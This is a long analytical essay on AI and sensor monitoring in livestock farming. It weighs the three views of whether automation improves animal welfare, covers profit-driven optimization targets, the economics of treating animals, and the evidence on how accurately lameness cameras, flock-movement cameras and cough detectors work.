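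The test identifies a harm that counting treated animals would miss. By design, though, it gives no weight to the animals on farms now, and applying it requires a judgement about what would happen without the tool. If a pig farm would stay open for another twenty years with or without microphones, the test gives no reason to withhold them, because they don't make the farm more durable. If disease and labour costs would otherwise have closed the farm, the microphones get today's pigs treated earlier, but they also keep the farm open, and many more pigs will spend their lives there.

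## The case that the outcome depends on design and rules

A farmer who installs a camera that detects lame cows could use it to treat them sooner, or to keep twice as many cows with the same staff. On a third view of automation, the outcome depends on what the camera's designers built it to detect, how many cows the law allows in the barn, who sees the records and whether better care is profitable.

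Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, support this view by imagining a sanctuary that exists only to look after its animals. Collars track the residents, software checks video for bullying and illness, and each animal gets its own dose of medicine. Apart from a few intrusive devices, such as rectal sensors, they find little to object to. They conclude that the problem is the use of AI to cut costs without ethical limits, rather than AI itself. They contrast the sanctuary with a real product, the X1, a shipping container developed by the UK start-up Better Origin. Its AI feeds insects on food waste, manages their growth and harvests them, and the owner doesn't need to know anything about the insects.

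### Dawkins's three conditions

Marian Dawkins argues in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) that technology will give animals better lives only under three conditions. The public and the industry must both accept that automated measures capture what "good welfare" means. Scientists must have evidence that the technology improves welfare on commercial farms. And the technology must bring financial, environmental and other benefits, so that companies find it worthwhile to put welfare first.

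Scientists have proposed so many measures of animal welfare, from lifespan to eye temperature, that it is difficult to agree on which to use. Dawkins hopes people will unite behind her definition of good welfare, which is that an animal is healthy and has what it wants. In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare*, she argues that the main welfare schemes all treat health as fundamental, and that "what animals want" gives weight to the animals' own view of their surroundings.

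Many popular measures of animal welfare are poor guides to what animals want. A cow's eye temperature falls when she is confined for hoof trimming, but it also falls when she gets food she especially likes. Stress hormones rise in animals that are trying to escape and in animals that are eating, mating or exercising by choice. Software that treated every hormone peak as suffering would sometimes misclassify pleasure as distress.

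Dawkins therefore wants researchers to test each measure before anyone builds it into an algorithm. They would first use choice experiments to establish what the animals want, then observe them in situations they seek out and situations they avoid. If a sound, posture or hormone pattern reliably differs between the two, the software can use it. Chicks' distress calls pass this test, but pigs' grunts don't yet, because those from rewarding and unpleasant situations overlap too much. Dawkins thinks machine learning may find differences that people miss.

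Someone who holds the nature account that Werkheiser describes may reject Dawkins's definition and think that a hen should live as hens do, whether or not she would choose to. Dawkins points out that animals don't want to be chased by a predator, even though that is natural too.

An animal's health can also conflict with what it wants. In the Belgian feeding experiments, broilers that ate as much as they liked died more often than rationed birds. The definition has no rule for weighing health against wants, so a person would still have to choose.

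Evidence from commercial farms is growing. Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues (2025) report in *The benefits of smart farming* that automated measurements of flock behaviour indicate broilers' welfare earlier and more accurately. Earlier detection is only a step towards the proof Dawkins asks for, that the birds then live better.

### Changing what pays

Rules and large buyers can make some welfare improvements profitable that would otherwise never pay for themselves. This helps address an apparent weakness in Dawkins's commercial condition. Constance Li, who co-founded a non-profit that works on farmed animals, asked at an industry summit in March 2024 what precision livestock farming would mean for those animals. Li reports in *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* that most people expected welfare to improve naturally. Li sees no reason to expect this by default, but argues that certifiers,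 retailers, regulators and consumers can push the technology towards better welfare.

Li's main example is the male dairy calf. Male calves give no milk and carry less muscle than beef cattle, so many British farms killed them at a few days old. In 2021 Red Tractor, a certification scheme that covers 95% of UK milk, barred its farms from doing this routinely. An investor told Li that sales of sexed semen, which produces mostly female calves, then rose steeply. Companies had sold it since the 1990s, and it now makes up 75% of UK dairy semen sales. The example suggests that a rule can spread a technology that has long been available. But the causal link is one investor's account, and farmers could comply cheaply, whereas a rule requiring more space for every cow would cost them much more.

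Government compensation can also weaken farmers' incentive to monitor for disease. According to Li, the US government had paid the egg and poultry industry more than $1 billion over two years for losses from bird flu. Standard practice is to kill the whole flock once symptoms appear. A farmer who expects compensation and will lose every bird anyway has little reason to buy a sensor that detects the first sick hen.

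Li would also change what welfare labels measure. Most labels certify what a farm provides, such as access to the outdoors, because checking whether the birds go outside takes too much labour. Sensors could count the birds that do, and labels could then reward farms for how their animals live. The obstacle is access to the data. Start-ups assure farmers that nobody, including the start-up, will see their records without permission. In a South Dakota State University poll of Midwestern farmers, privacy was the second-biggest concern about the technology, after cost. Inspectors may therefore never see the data an outcome-based label would need.

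Large buyers can influence farms more directly. According to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026), every farm that supplies milk to the British retailer M&S is getting AI monitoring that tracks changes in how well cows walk. How much this helps the cows will depend on what farmers do when a cow starts to limp.

### Who shapes the tools

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch worry that farms with the worst conditions will gain most from automated monitoring. Workers who inspect chickens in cages stacked four high must climb to the top tier while breathing ammonia-rich air, so automation saves especially unpleasant labour on these farms. If the savings help cage systems gain market share, the average bird could end up worse off even though monitoring helps every caged bird.

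Suppose welfare scores 2 out of 10 in cages and 6 in barns, and half of all birds live in each. The average is 4. If monitoring raises the score in cages to 3, but the share of birds in cages grows to 80%, the average falls to 3.6. These numbers are invented for illustration, and Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch don't estimate how far the market will shift. They point out that cage manufacturers already advertise "high-tech poultry cages", and that several major producing countries have weak welfare laws.

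Some consider a ban on AI in farming unworkable because lawmakers would have to separate it from ordinary computing, which will increasingly include AI. They propose a code of practice instead. Companies could not use AI to justify raising maximum stocking densities (the number or weight of animals in a given space) or moving towards cages. They would have to publish the types and numbers of welfare problems their systems detect, and how they respond. They would be responsible for problems that their systems detect but nobody treats, and could not make the detectors less sensitive to reduce false alarms. Farmers would continue to make the decisions they make now.

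The rule about sensitivity is aimed at companies that would set their detectors to miss injuries, which outsiders would struggle to notice. If 1,000 hens have broken keel bones, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. A company that finds treatment unprofitable could adjust the detector to flag only the 100 worst cases and still truthfully advertise that it monitors for fractures. Publishing the number of detected problems would not expose this, because a less sensitive detector finds fewer fractures and so makes the farm look better. Inspectors would also need to know the setting or examine a sample of hens themselves.

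Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, took the argument to farm vets at the London Vet Show, warning that the sector faces a "fork in the road" (Simpson, 2025, *Vets at risk of being bypassed by AI use on farms*). He sees a chance to revolutionise welfare auditing if regulators get access to farm data. He fears that without independent audits, companies will advertise welfare innovations that nobody has checked, or "gamify" welfare by improving a set of scores while real care declines. Paul Horwood, who heads the farm division of a large UK veterinary group, explained that companies that make AI for pet clinics design it for vets, but on farms the user is the farmer, so developers can leave vets out.

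A policy brief from SEFARI, a group of Scottish research institutes, gives similar warnings about the equipment itself. *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming* (Baxter, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) describes a market led by "technology push", in which developers supply products whether or not farmers asked for them. It cites a 2021 review of sensor systems on sale for pigs, which found that only 5% had been externally validated, meaning tested on farms and animals that the developers had not used to build the system. Companies have also adapted wearable sensors made for dairy cows to sheep and even pigs, and the devices may be too heavy or awkward for these much smaller animals.

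Baxter and colleagues propose that every device should follow the medical principle "first do no harm" and pass quality checks like those for human wearables. They want farmers, vets and animal welfare scientists to take part in development. Their interviews with Norwegian sheep farmers suggest why farmers alone can't speak for the animals. Some farmers felt that tracking had brought them closer to their sheep, but they mostly described watching the animals or making better-informed decisions about them. Baxter and colleagues note how little the farmers' accounts covered the sheep's side of the relationship.

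### Too little influence, or too much delay

Critics doubt that outsiders have the influence this view requires. Tucker-Davis (2025), in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake*, argues that animal advocates who support the technology for its short-term benefits will help entrench factory farming. Even some supporters of ethical design concede that much depends on the industry's willingness to take part. *Animal-centred AI* (2024) proposes that ethicists, computer scientists and welfare scientists work together, but adds that this can succeed only if companies join at the design stage.

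Voluntary principles are especially vulnerable to this criticism. *Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (2026), which developed a scenario for 2032 with people in the sector, recommends ethical guidelines and better guidance on sharing data. But Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch cite a review of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which concluded that AI ethics "mainly serves as a marketing strategy". They say their own principles would have to be enforced, and acknowledge that progress towards a European ban on cages has stalled under industry lobbying.

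Opponents of the technology also need influence. Advocates who can't persuade a government to limit crowding are unlikely to persuade it to keep AI out of barns. An activist quoted in Plant Based News' *AI Caught In ‘Tug-Of-War’ Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* hopes to gain that influence by allying with labour unions, environmental groups and small farmers. The same alliance could campaign for limits on stocking density. Tucker-Davis has also accepted, in an online discussion, that the technology will probably arrive and that complete disengagement would be a mistake. How to engage remains in dispute. Critics can still argue that steering the technology takes inspectors and money every year, and that praising its welfare uses makes its other uses more respectable.

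Optimists worry that waiting for proof leaves animals ill. *Stockmanship still vital amid rise in artificial intelligence*, in Farmers Weekly, reported that 42% of 300 UK and Irish livestock farmers surveyed used smart technology, and 76% of those users said it had improved animal health and welfare. Extra trials would also burden young companies that are short of money. Investors at the summit Li attended said that venture capital for agricultural technology had fallen from over $50 billion in 2021 to $15 billion in 2023. Robert Hyde, a vet school professor who co-founded an AI company, told the London Vet Show that tight regulation would be best but is "quite unrealistic" because of a lack of funding.

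Delaying a tool's sale harms animals only if the tool works, and the opinions of farmers who paid for it are weak evidence that it does. Selling too early can also damage trust. The Norwegian farmers told Baxter and colleagues that they had bought unfinished products from start-ups that then failed, leaving them with expensive equipment that nobody could service. A requirement to check before sale that a collar gives accurate readings and doesn't injure sheep seems modest.

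The optimists' objection is stronger against a demand for proof that animals on commercial farms live better. That proof can't be a condition of first use, because researchers can't gather it until some farms have installed the system. Regulators or retailers could instead require it before a company makes a welfare claim on a label, or before a buyer extends a system to all its suppliers. The Oklahoma feedlot trial shows that such tests are possible.

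### Four questions that divide the three views

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and each view needs different answers.

| Question | Monitoring will improve lives | Automation will entrench intensive farming | The outcome depends on design and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the systems optimize? | Health and production, which mostly improve together | Output and cost, even at the animals' expense | Whatever people choose, which could include what animals want |
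| Does detection lead to better lives? | Usually, because treating animals pays | Too rarely, because farms leave the causes in place | Yes, if someone has the duty and the means to act |
| Do savings lead to more animals or more crowding? | No, or too little to cancel the gains | Yes | Not if rules prevent it |
| Can anyone outside the industry change the objectives? | They may not need to, because farmers' interests are enough | No, or not enough to matter | Yes |

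The view that the outcome depends on design and rules is least developed on how many animals are farmed. Dawkins's conditions concern how well animals live, and the code that Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose restricts crowding and cages. A country could satisfy both and still farm many more chickens by building more barns.

This view also depends more than the other two on people outside the industry being able to change what the systems are for. If they can't, good design and good rules will appear only where they suit producers. Which of the other two views is right would then depend on how often producers' interests match those of their animals.

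## What the systems are told to optimize

A camera that watches cows walk out of the milking parlour can have three objectives, usually chosen by different people. Engineers choose the training target, which the model learns to reproduce. For a lameness camera, this is usually the score that a vet or trained observer gave each cow in a set of videos. The controller's target is the quantity that an automatic system raises or lowers, such as feed cost per kilogram of growth. If a system only sends alerts, the rule for sending them takes the place of this target. The buyer's aim is what the farm hopes to gain from the purchase, often higher profit or less labour.

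Welfare can be considered at one of these levels but not the others. A lameness model learns from signs of pain, yet a farmer may use its scores to decide which cows to send to slaughter. A farmer who is fond of the cows may buy a collar whose software detects only when they are in heat. Engineers can therefore design a camera to improve welfare, and farms can buy the same camera for profit.

Most dairy systems in the research literature only produce the output they were trained to predict, such as whether a cow is lame or healthy. *Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 sensor systems for cow health from work published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 91% interpret sensor data, and three systems (2%) combine the result with other information, such as the cost of medicines. None recommends or carries out an action, so the farmer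 decides what to use the information for. The review leaves out devices designed mainly for production, and commercial software may do more than the published systems.

Many models for mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, are trained to predict the number of cells in the milk, which rises with infection but doesn't measure how much the udder hurts. Someone must then decide how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer false alarms. One mastitis system in the review favors busy farmers over sick cows in this trade-off. Its specificity is about 99.8%, so it almost never flags a healthy cow, but it finds only 38 to 53% of the sick ones.

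### Comfort as one term in a formula

A controller's target is easiest to examine when an engineer writes it out. Amiri (2026), in *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy*, does so for a closed barn in Iran that holds 120 fattening cattle. Every five minutes, the software lists possible settings for the fans, heaters and dampers, predicts how each would change the barn's climate, and selects the one with the lowest cost:

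*Cost = (a × discomfort) + (b × energy) + (c × safety risk) + (d × equipment conflict) − (e × biological benefit)*

Discomfort rises when conditions leave the preferred range. The equipment conflict term penalizes settings in which machines work against each other. The biological benefit comes from a second model that estimates growth, feed intake, feed efficiency and body heat once a day. The weights *a* to *e* determine how much discomfort the controller allows to save energy.

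The weights on discomfort and energy cost can change how fast the fans run, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that on a hot afternoon full fan speed scores 1 for discomfort and 6 for energy cost, half speed scores 4 and 2, and the other terms are equal. If both weights are 1, full speed totals 7 and half speed totals 6, so the fans stay at half speed. If the weight on discomfort is 2, the totals become 8 and 10, so the fans run at full speed for the same cattle in the same weather.

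In Amiri's design, the weights also change as the cattle grow. When they are growing fast and producing a lot of heat, the controller gives comfort a higher priority. Later, when they gain less from each kilogram of feed, it penalizes feed use more strongly and balances energy use against growth. The extra cooling probably helps the cattle when they need it, but a steer that has almost stopped gaining weight still feels the heat. The discomfort term also covers only the barn's climate, so a cool steer with no room to lie down comfortably would add nothing to it. Amiri has tested the system only in simulation.

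Feeding systems often leave animal comfort out of their objectives. *Precision Feeding of Feedlot Calves Based on Phenotypic Production Profiles I* describes its approach as "a profit maximizing reformulation" of the diet. *Daily diet adjustments based on predefined group feeding curves* starts from the pig sector's need to produce protein "at the lowest possible cost". Feed is an obvious target for savings because it accounts for around two-thirds of the cost of fattening a pig, according to *Sensor-Based Precision Feeding Systems in Animal Production*.

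A target like this needn't harm the pigs. Conventional farms give every pig in a group the same series of three to six diets, so many animals get nutrients they can't use. Matching feed more closely to each pig's needs saves money and reduces pollution from manure. But if two diets cost the same and produced the same growth, the controller would rank them equally even if one left the pigs hungrier.

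On Berckmans's argument about feed energy, a controller would also have a reason to reduce stress, but only as far as stress reduces output.

### What researchers study and what farms buy

Researchers say they aim at welfare more often than at production. *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) classified the goals of 264 publications. Animal health and welfare was a goal of 63.6% of them and the only goal of 39.8%. Production was a goal of 51.1% and the only goal of 27.3%.

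These figures suggest that the field doesn't exist only to increase output, but they probably overstate its concern for how birds feel. Rowe and colleagues put health and welfare in one category, so a detector for a disease that slows growth counts the same as a study of what hens want. When a publication didn't state its goal, one of the reviewers inferred it. Researchers also have reasons to mention welfare, and Tuyttens and colleagues observe that people praise the technology's benefits for animals in grant applications, among other places.

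Very little of this work had reached farms. Of the 264 publications, 254 described prototypes. The other ten covered a camera system for broilers and sensors for things such as temperature, dust, ammonia and cracks in eggs. A more recent review, *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare*, still finds that most use of these tools in poultry is experimental.

Dairy farms have bought more technology, with a different order of priorities. Tuyttens and colleagues take their Italian figures from *A Survey of Italian Dairy Farmers’ Propensity for Precision Livestock Farming Tools* (Abeni, Petrera and Galli, 2019). In 2016, technicians interviewed 490 farmers in Cremona, one of Italy's most intensive dairy provinces. Nearly half of their farms automatically detected when cows were in heat and 39.4% automatically recorded milk yields, but only one farm automatically monitored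 hoof health or walking problems.

About half of the farmers said they would be interested in a system to monitor lameness, so the gap doesn't mean they were indifferent to it. Fewer lameness sensors were also available. According to a 2016 review that both Rowe and Tuyttens cite, companies sold only two, compared with at least 11 motion sensors for detecting when cows are in heat.

Abeni and colleagues also asked what would encourage farmers to buy new technology. On a scale of 1 to 5, higher profit scored 4.98, lower labour costs or more efficient labour 4.90, and better monitoring of heat and health 4.84. These scores are too close to say much about which reason matters most. Heat and health monitoring were combined in a single item, and welfare wasn't listed as a separate reason, so the survey doesn't measure how many farmers would pay for welfare alone.

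Newer surveys confirm that heat detectors and other activity sensors have spread, but the surveys count different things, so their results can't be read as a trend.

| Place and year | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2013 | 39% of dairy farmers had sensor systems, mostly with milking robots | Sani and colleagues |
| Cremona, Italy, 2016 | 48.6% of dairy farms detected heat automatically; 0.2% monitored walking | Abeni and colleagues |
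| Switzerland, 2018 | 35% of dairy farms had sensor systems | Sani and colleagues |
| Ireland, 2018 | 8% of dairy farms had adopted the technology | Sani and colleagues |
| Italy, 2020 | 78% of dairy farms in one study had adopted the technology | Sani and colleagues |

The most recent Italian survey, *Smart Enough?* (2026), collected answers from 53 dairy farms between May and November 2025. Of these farms, 52.8% used collars and 18.9% used pedometers. When asked what a future device should monitor, 47.2% of respondents chose health problems, 43.4% calving, 35.8% heat and 24.5% lameness. The sample is small, and the voluntary online questionnaire probably attracted farmers who like technology. The survey gives no figure for lameness detectors in use, so it can't show whether the 0.2% has grown. It describes automated lameness detection as still largely at the research or pilot stage, although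 commercial cameras exist and M&S is installing monitoring on the dairy farms that supply it.

US dairy farms with at least two classes of precision technology (for milking, breeding or data) earn an estimated 13% higher net returns than farms with none, according to *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026), which used national surveys from 2000 to 2021. Users also spend less on labour, vets and medicine. Lower vet bills could mean that the cows are healthier or that farms sell sick cows instead of treating them, and the spending figures don't show which. By 2021, farms that kept production records for each cow were among those supplying at least 90% of US milk. Farmers use these records to decide which cows to breed from and which to cull.

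### Why the aims differ

Heat detection sells partly because farmers can easily act on it. When a collar indicates that a cow is in heat, the farmer inseminates her, and a pregnancy has an obvious value. With a lameness score, the farmer still has to find out what is wrong with the foot, who will trim it and whether the cow will recover. Sani and colleagues argue that farmers usually invest according to the expected return, and that researchers seldom calculate it. Many researchers are still trying to improve detection with newer algorithms, although accuracy has improved little.

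Rowe and colleagues add that researchers often fail to involve manufacturers from the start and that few systems go through trials on commercial farms. Dairy farming had a long head start, with electronic milk meters on sale in the 1970s and heat detectors in the 1980s. Poultry farmers also have small profit margins, and each bird is worth little.

Farmers' ideas about welfare also influence which devices they buy. Tuyttens and colleagues report that farmers tend to equate welfare with health and performance, and generally think their animals' welfare is already adequate. Farmers who hold these views have little reason to buy a device that measures frustration.

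A farm can only optimize what it records. *Data recording and use of data tools for pig health management* reports a survey of 202 people in pig farming, nearly all of whom said their farms recorded deaths, treatments and feed intake. Around a quarter to two-fifths said they didn't record abnormal behaviour or whether treatments had worked. A system trained on such records could more easily learn when farms give medicine than whether it helps. A similar share didn't record growth, so the gaps aren't confined to welfare.

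Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?* argues that uses of AI to raise productivity greatly outnumber uses to improve welfare, though it gives examples rather than a count. Its stronger evidence is the industry's record with older technology. Meat companies quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanized slaughter. But they largely avoided immunocastration, an injection that can replace surgical castration, and egg-sexing methods that could let hatcheries avoid killing male chicks. Both alternatives worked, but most companies saw too little reason to pay for them.

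### What the products measure and promise

CattleEye, a dairy-cow camera system sold by the equipment company GEA, shows how closely welfare and profit can be linked. It measures how well each cow walks and how much fat she carries, then identifies cows that need hoof trimming or treatment. Farmers can also use the body-fat data to decide whether to change the feed or regroup the herd.

GEA's *Turn everyday cow movement into reliable herd management insights* promises to save time and calls lameness and poor body condition "two of the costliest issues in any dairy herd". GEA's *A New Era in Lameness Detection* mentions reduced welfare alongside vet bills, lost milk and early culling, and calls hoof disease a financial risk. The sales argument is mostly about money, although the systems are trained to detect something close to what the cow cares about.

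According to Business Wales (2021), a Welsh farmer who used CattleEye in a project with the University of Liverpool said the industry needed to tackle lameness for the cows' welfare, to satisfy milk buyers and to strengthen the business. The camera provided scores, but the farm had to decide how to use them. It doubled the hoof trimmers' visits from one to two a month to make better use of the information.

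For pigs, SoundTalks and eYeGrow have different targets. SoundTalks' cough alerts let staff treat respiratory disease before the pigs lose much growth, which benefits both the pig and the farmer if treatment works. eYeGrow, Fancom's weighing camera, measures only weight, and Berckmans says it benefits the farmer by providing accurate, real-time data for more efficient management. IBM's Pig Scale, which Open Philanthropy mentions, serves a similar purpose by helping farms send pigs to slaughter at the best weight.

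Software products for chicken farms mostly monitor flocks. The Thai producer CPF's software, for example, compares the flock's average weight with the growth plan. Fancom's eYeNamic, the camera system that Rowe and colleagues found on sale, measures where broilers are in the house and how active they are. One publication on it calls these measures "valuable indicators of animal welfare". Rowe and colleagues cite a supporting study in which activity and distribution correlated with sores on the birds' feet and legs. A farmer warned of possible sores can dry out the litter, or do nothing because he expects the flock to reach slaughter weight anyway.

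AudioT detects chickens' distress calls, which can indicate disease or birds crushing one another. This comes close to measuring how the birds feel, but farms still have a financial reason to respond, because crushed and diseased birds bring in less money.

### When treatment pays

After an alert, a farm has to decide what to do with the animal. If profit is the only consideration, treatment is worthwhile when

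*chance that treatment works × loss avoided > cost of treatment*

In this example with invented figures, a dairy cow and a broiler are both lame, and treatment works 80% of the time for either. Curing the cow avoids a $300 loss, and treating her costs $60. The expected saving is 0.8 × $300 = $240, so the farm gains $180 by treating her. Curing the broiler avoids a $2 loss, but catching, examining and treating it costs $5. The expected saving is 0.8 × $2 = $1.60, so the farm loses $3.40 by treating it.

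The figure for the cow is realistic in scale. Dairy Business MEA's *CattleEye data unlocks genetic solutions to lameness in dairy cows* (2025) gives the average cost of lameness as about $350 to $400 a year per affected cow. Treatment would not avoid all of that, because a cow may lose milk before she recovers. But even if half the cows that the camera flags are healthy, and the farm pays $60 for every flagged cow, the expected saving of $120 per flagged cow is still twice the cost.

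An older cow may be sent to slaughter early instead. If the farmer already plans to replace her next month, curing her might avoid a loss of only $50, and the expected saving of $40 is less than the $60 cost. For the lame broiler, the cheapest responses are to kill it or to leave it. Killing it quickly may spare it days of pain, while leaving it costs nothing until it dies or reaches slaughter weight. The same accurate alert can therefore lead to treatment, culling or neglect.

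Treating the whole flock at once can make treatment profitable for chickens. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 birds in a house are ill, and medicine in the drinking water costs 5 cents a bird. Treatment costs $1,000 and saves 0.8 × 1,000 × $2 = $1,600. This helps explain why so many poultry monitoring products are designed to detect outbreaks and changes in the flock. Medicine in the water can stop an infection, but it doesn't treat individual injuries such as a broken leg.

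By the same formula, spending $5 to treat the single broiler, with an 80% chance of success, is justified only if a cure is worth at least $6.25. The bird's market value is $2, so someone would have to value its recovery at another $4.25. A farmer might do so out of concern for the bird, and a retailer or government could add that value through a payment or a penalty. A more accurate camera can't make up the difference, because even a treatment that always worked would save only $2.

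### Which problems reduce profit

The same reasoning separates welfare problems that farms already have a financial reason to solve from those they can ignore.

| Problem | Effect on the farm's profit |
|---|---|
| Deaths before slaughter | The farm loses the animal and the feed it has eaten |
| Outbreaks of respiratory disease | Animals eat less and grow more slowly |
| Lameness in dairy cows | Cows give less milk, are less fertile and leave the herd earlier |
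| Heat stress | Growth slows, but cooling uses energy |
| Injury or lameness in one broiler | The loss is usually smaller than the cost of treatment |
| Boredom and frustration | The cost in feed energy is unknown and may be small |
| Close confinement | Profit often rises, because more animals share a building |
| Fast growth | Profit usually rises, despite extra deaths and lameness |

Preventing even the deaths at the top of the table is profitable only up to a point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each chick and its feed cost $2 and each surviving bird sells for $3. A house with 20,000 birds and 3% mortality loses 600 birds and earns $18,200. If the farmer adds 1,000 birds and crowding raises mortality to 4%, 840 birds die and the house earns $18,480. The farmer makes $280 more, and 240 more birds die. A controller that maximized profit would choose the fuller house, even though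 it counted every death as a loss.

Products that monitor boredom or confinement are also hard to sell. Tuyttens and colleagues expect farmers to favour measures of problems that are neither built into the production system nor very difficult to solve. An alarm for boredom in a bare pen might sound all day, and the farmer could stop it only by changing the pen.

Breeders have selected broilers for fast growth. According to Rowe and colleagues, the birds' growth rate has increased by 400% since the 1960s, and they now reach their target weight in six weeks or less. This rapid growth contributes to lameness, sudden death, skin sores and ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen). Rowe and colleagues cite research that identifies slower-growing breeds, more space and longer periods of darkness as the changes that would most improve broilers' welfare. Farmers can make all of these changes without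 AI, but slower-growing breeds and more space usually make chicken more expensive to produce.

Fast growth does have a financial cost. In the Belgian feeding experiments, fewer birds died when they grew more slowly, and in a house of 20,000 the difference would be 380 birds. The farm would have to weigh the value of those birds against the cost of any extra days in the barn. If it considered only profit, it would value the birds' sounder legs only for the meat they saved.

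## Do sensors detect poor welfare, and do the animals then do better?

A camera helps a lame cow only if the software recognizes that she is lame, someone responds and the response works. Researchers have tested the first step far more often than the other two, so evidence that a system is accurate is much easier to find than evidence that animals live better because of it.

### Cameras that score movement

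Vets and trained observers score lameness by eye from the arch of the cow's back, the length of her stride and how evenly she puts weight on her legs. Lameness cameras are designed to reproduce that score.

CattleEye uses an inexpensive surveillance camera above the passage where cows leave the milking parlour. According to *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection*, the software needs at least 40 frames, recorded over two seconds. The footage goes to the company's servers, where a program tracks each cow from frame to frame before the analysis begins.

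Other systems track points on the cow's body. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies of automated lameness detection, describes one that uses three programs. A neural network marks the points in each video frame, a second program links the frames to keep track of each cow, and a third uses the arch of her back and the position of her head to classify her as lame or sound. Another design uses an overhead depth camera to measure how much her hips rise and fall. In its test, it detected every lame cow but also flagged a quarter of the sound ones.

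Collars and leg sensors record behaviour instead of gait. In one study that Hudson and colleagues cite, lame cows spent 13.0 hours a day lying down, compared with 10.9 for other cows. In another, 21 of 38 lame cows had become less active seven to ten days before anyone could see that they were lame. This early warning is useful, but cows also become less active for other reasons, so a drop in activity alone can't show that a cow has a painful foot.

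Chickens are too numerous and too alike to follow individually for weeks, so Dawkins's OPTICFLOCK cameras measure the movement of the whole flock using a method called optical flow. *Active walking in broiler chickens* explains that software compares the brightness of each part of the image with its brightness a moment later, and a change means that something has moved. *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion* describes a version that divides each frame into 1,200 blocks and estimates the movement in each block four times a second.

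The software then summarizes these estimates with four statistics. The mean measures how active the flock is, and the variance measures how widely movement varies around the mean. Skew describes whether the distribution is lopsided, and kurtosis reflects how many extreme values it contains. A flock in which most birds sit while a few walk briskly could have the same mean as one in which every bird moves a little, but the other statistics would differ.

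These patterns carry information about welfare. Flocks that move more on average also score better when observers watch individual birds walk. In an earlier study by Dawkins and colleagues, cited in *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare*, skew had a correlation of 0.57 with hock burn, a sore on the leg joint. Skew therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in hock burn between flocks, which is enough to warn of a problem but not to diagnose it.

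The October 2025 study by Dawkins and colleagues tested whether the cameras add anything to the records farms already keep. Faunalytics' *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers* summarizes the design. The researchers followed 40 flocks on one farm in the European Union and 48 on one farm in the United States between December 2020 and August 2024. Incomplete records reduced the American sample to 34. Flocks averaged 23,170 birds on the European farm and 18,800 on the American one. The researchers used data from the first 15 days of the birds' lives to compare how well farm records, camera data and the two together predicted what later happened to the flock.

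| Average per flock | European farm | American farm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3.99% by day 42 | 9.56% by day 52 |
| Hock burn | 1.63% | Not recorded |
| Foot sores | 2.63% | Not recorded |
| Kilograms of feed per kilogram gained | 1.68 | 1.91 |

From day two, the combined data predicted every outcome on both farms more accurately. The cameras were especially useful in the first days, when water meters often recorded nothing or gave implausibly high readings. Data from the first three days of life helped predict how many birds would die by the end. The system couldn't tell whether a weak flock had arrived from the hatchery in poor health or was suffering from conditions in the barn. It could also miss a small group of sick birds in a flock that looked healthy overall.

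Because there was only one farm on each continent, it is uncertain how well the predictions would transfer to other farms. McDonald's helped fund the lead researcher's grant, and the researcher sits on the company's advisory council on chicken sustainability.

The study found no link between movement and feed conversion, although farmers often assume that active birds waste feed. A follow-up paper, *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion*, did find a link. If that link holds on other farms, farmers who want to save feed have no reason to prefer inactive birds.

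### Coughs and faces

Sound analysis works much like image analysis. A microphone records the room, and software cuts the recording into short pieces and measures how loud each is at different pitches. A model trained on labelled recordings then sorts the pieces into categories such as coughs, sneezes, calls and silence. When coughs become frequent enough, the system sends an alert. *Advances in Audio Classification and Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Health*, a January 2026 review, reports strong potential for detecting disease in pigs early, since farms otherwise rely on visual checks and laboratory tests that often find an infection only after it has spread.

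The timing of alerts varies a great deal. In the blind test that Berckmans describes, SoundTalks monitors detected one outbreak five days before the farmer started treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Monitoring of Respiratory Health Conditions* reports two less successful studies, in which researchers infected pigs with a bacterium that causes pneumonia. In the first, the alert came 55 days after infection, and 27 days after laboratory tests had shown that the disease was spreading to other pigs. In the second, the monitor's respiratory score rose but never triggered an alert, although some pigs had died by day ten.

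This is probably because SoundTalks designed the device for large groups, and a few coughing pigs in a small experimental room may not reach its threshold. It may therefore also miss coughing on farms that keep pigs in small groups. In a working pig nursery, however, the same product's score rose and fell with the amount of influenza virus in the pigs' saliva, according to *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population*.

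A June 2026 pilot, *Pilot Room-Level Acoustic and Physiological Monitoring of Respiratory Disturbance in Pigs*, followed 40 pigs in two rooms for 28 days after researchers exposed one group to *Klebsiella* bacteria. A score that combined sound with measurements such as body temperature distinguished the two rooms from day eight. But each group had only one room, so other differences between the rooms could have contributed to the result. The researchers want tests in more rooms and on commercial farms before anyone uses the method routinely.

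*Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* describes a system that recognized chicken sneezes with 66.7% sensitivity, missing a third of them. In another experiment the paper cites, one method of classifying calls identified three respiratory diseases with 41% accuracy. Combining several sources of evidence raised this to 91%.

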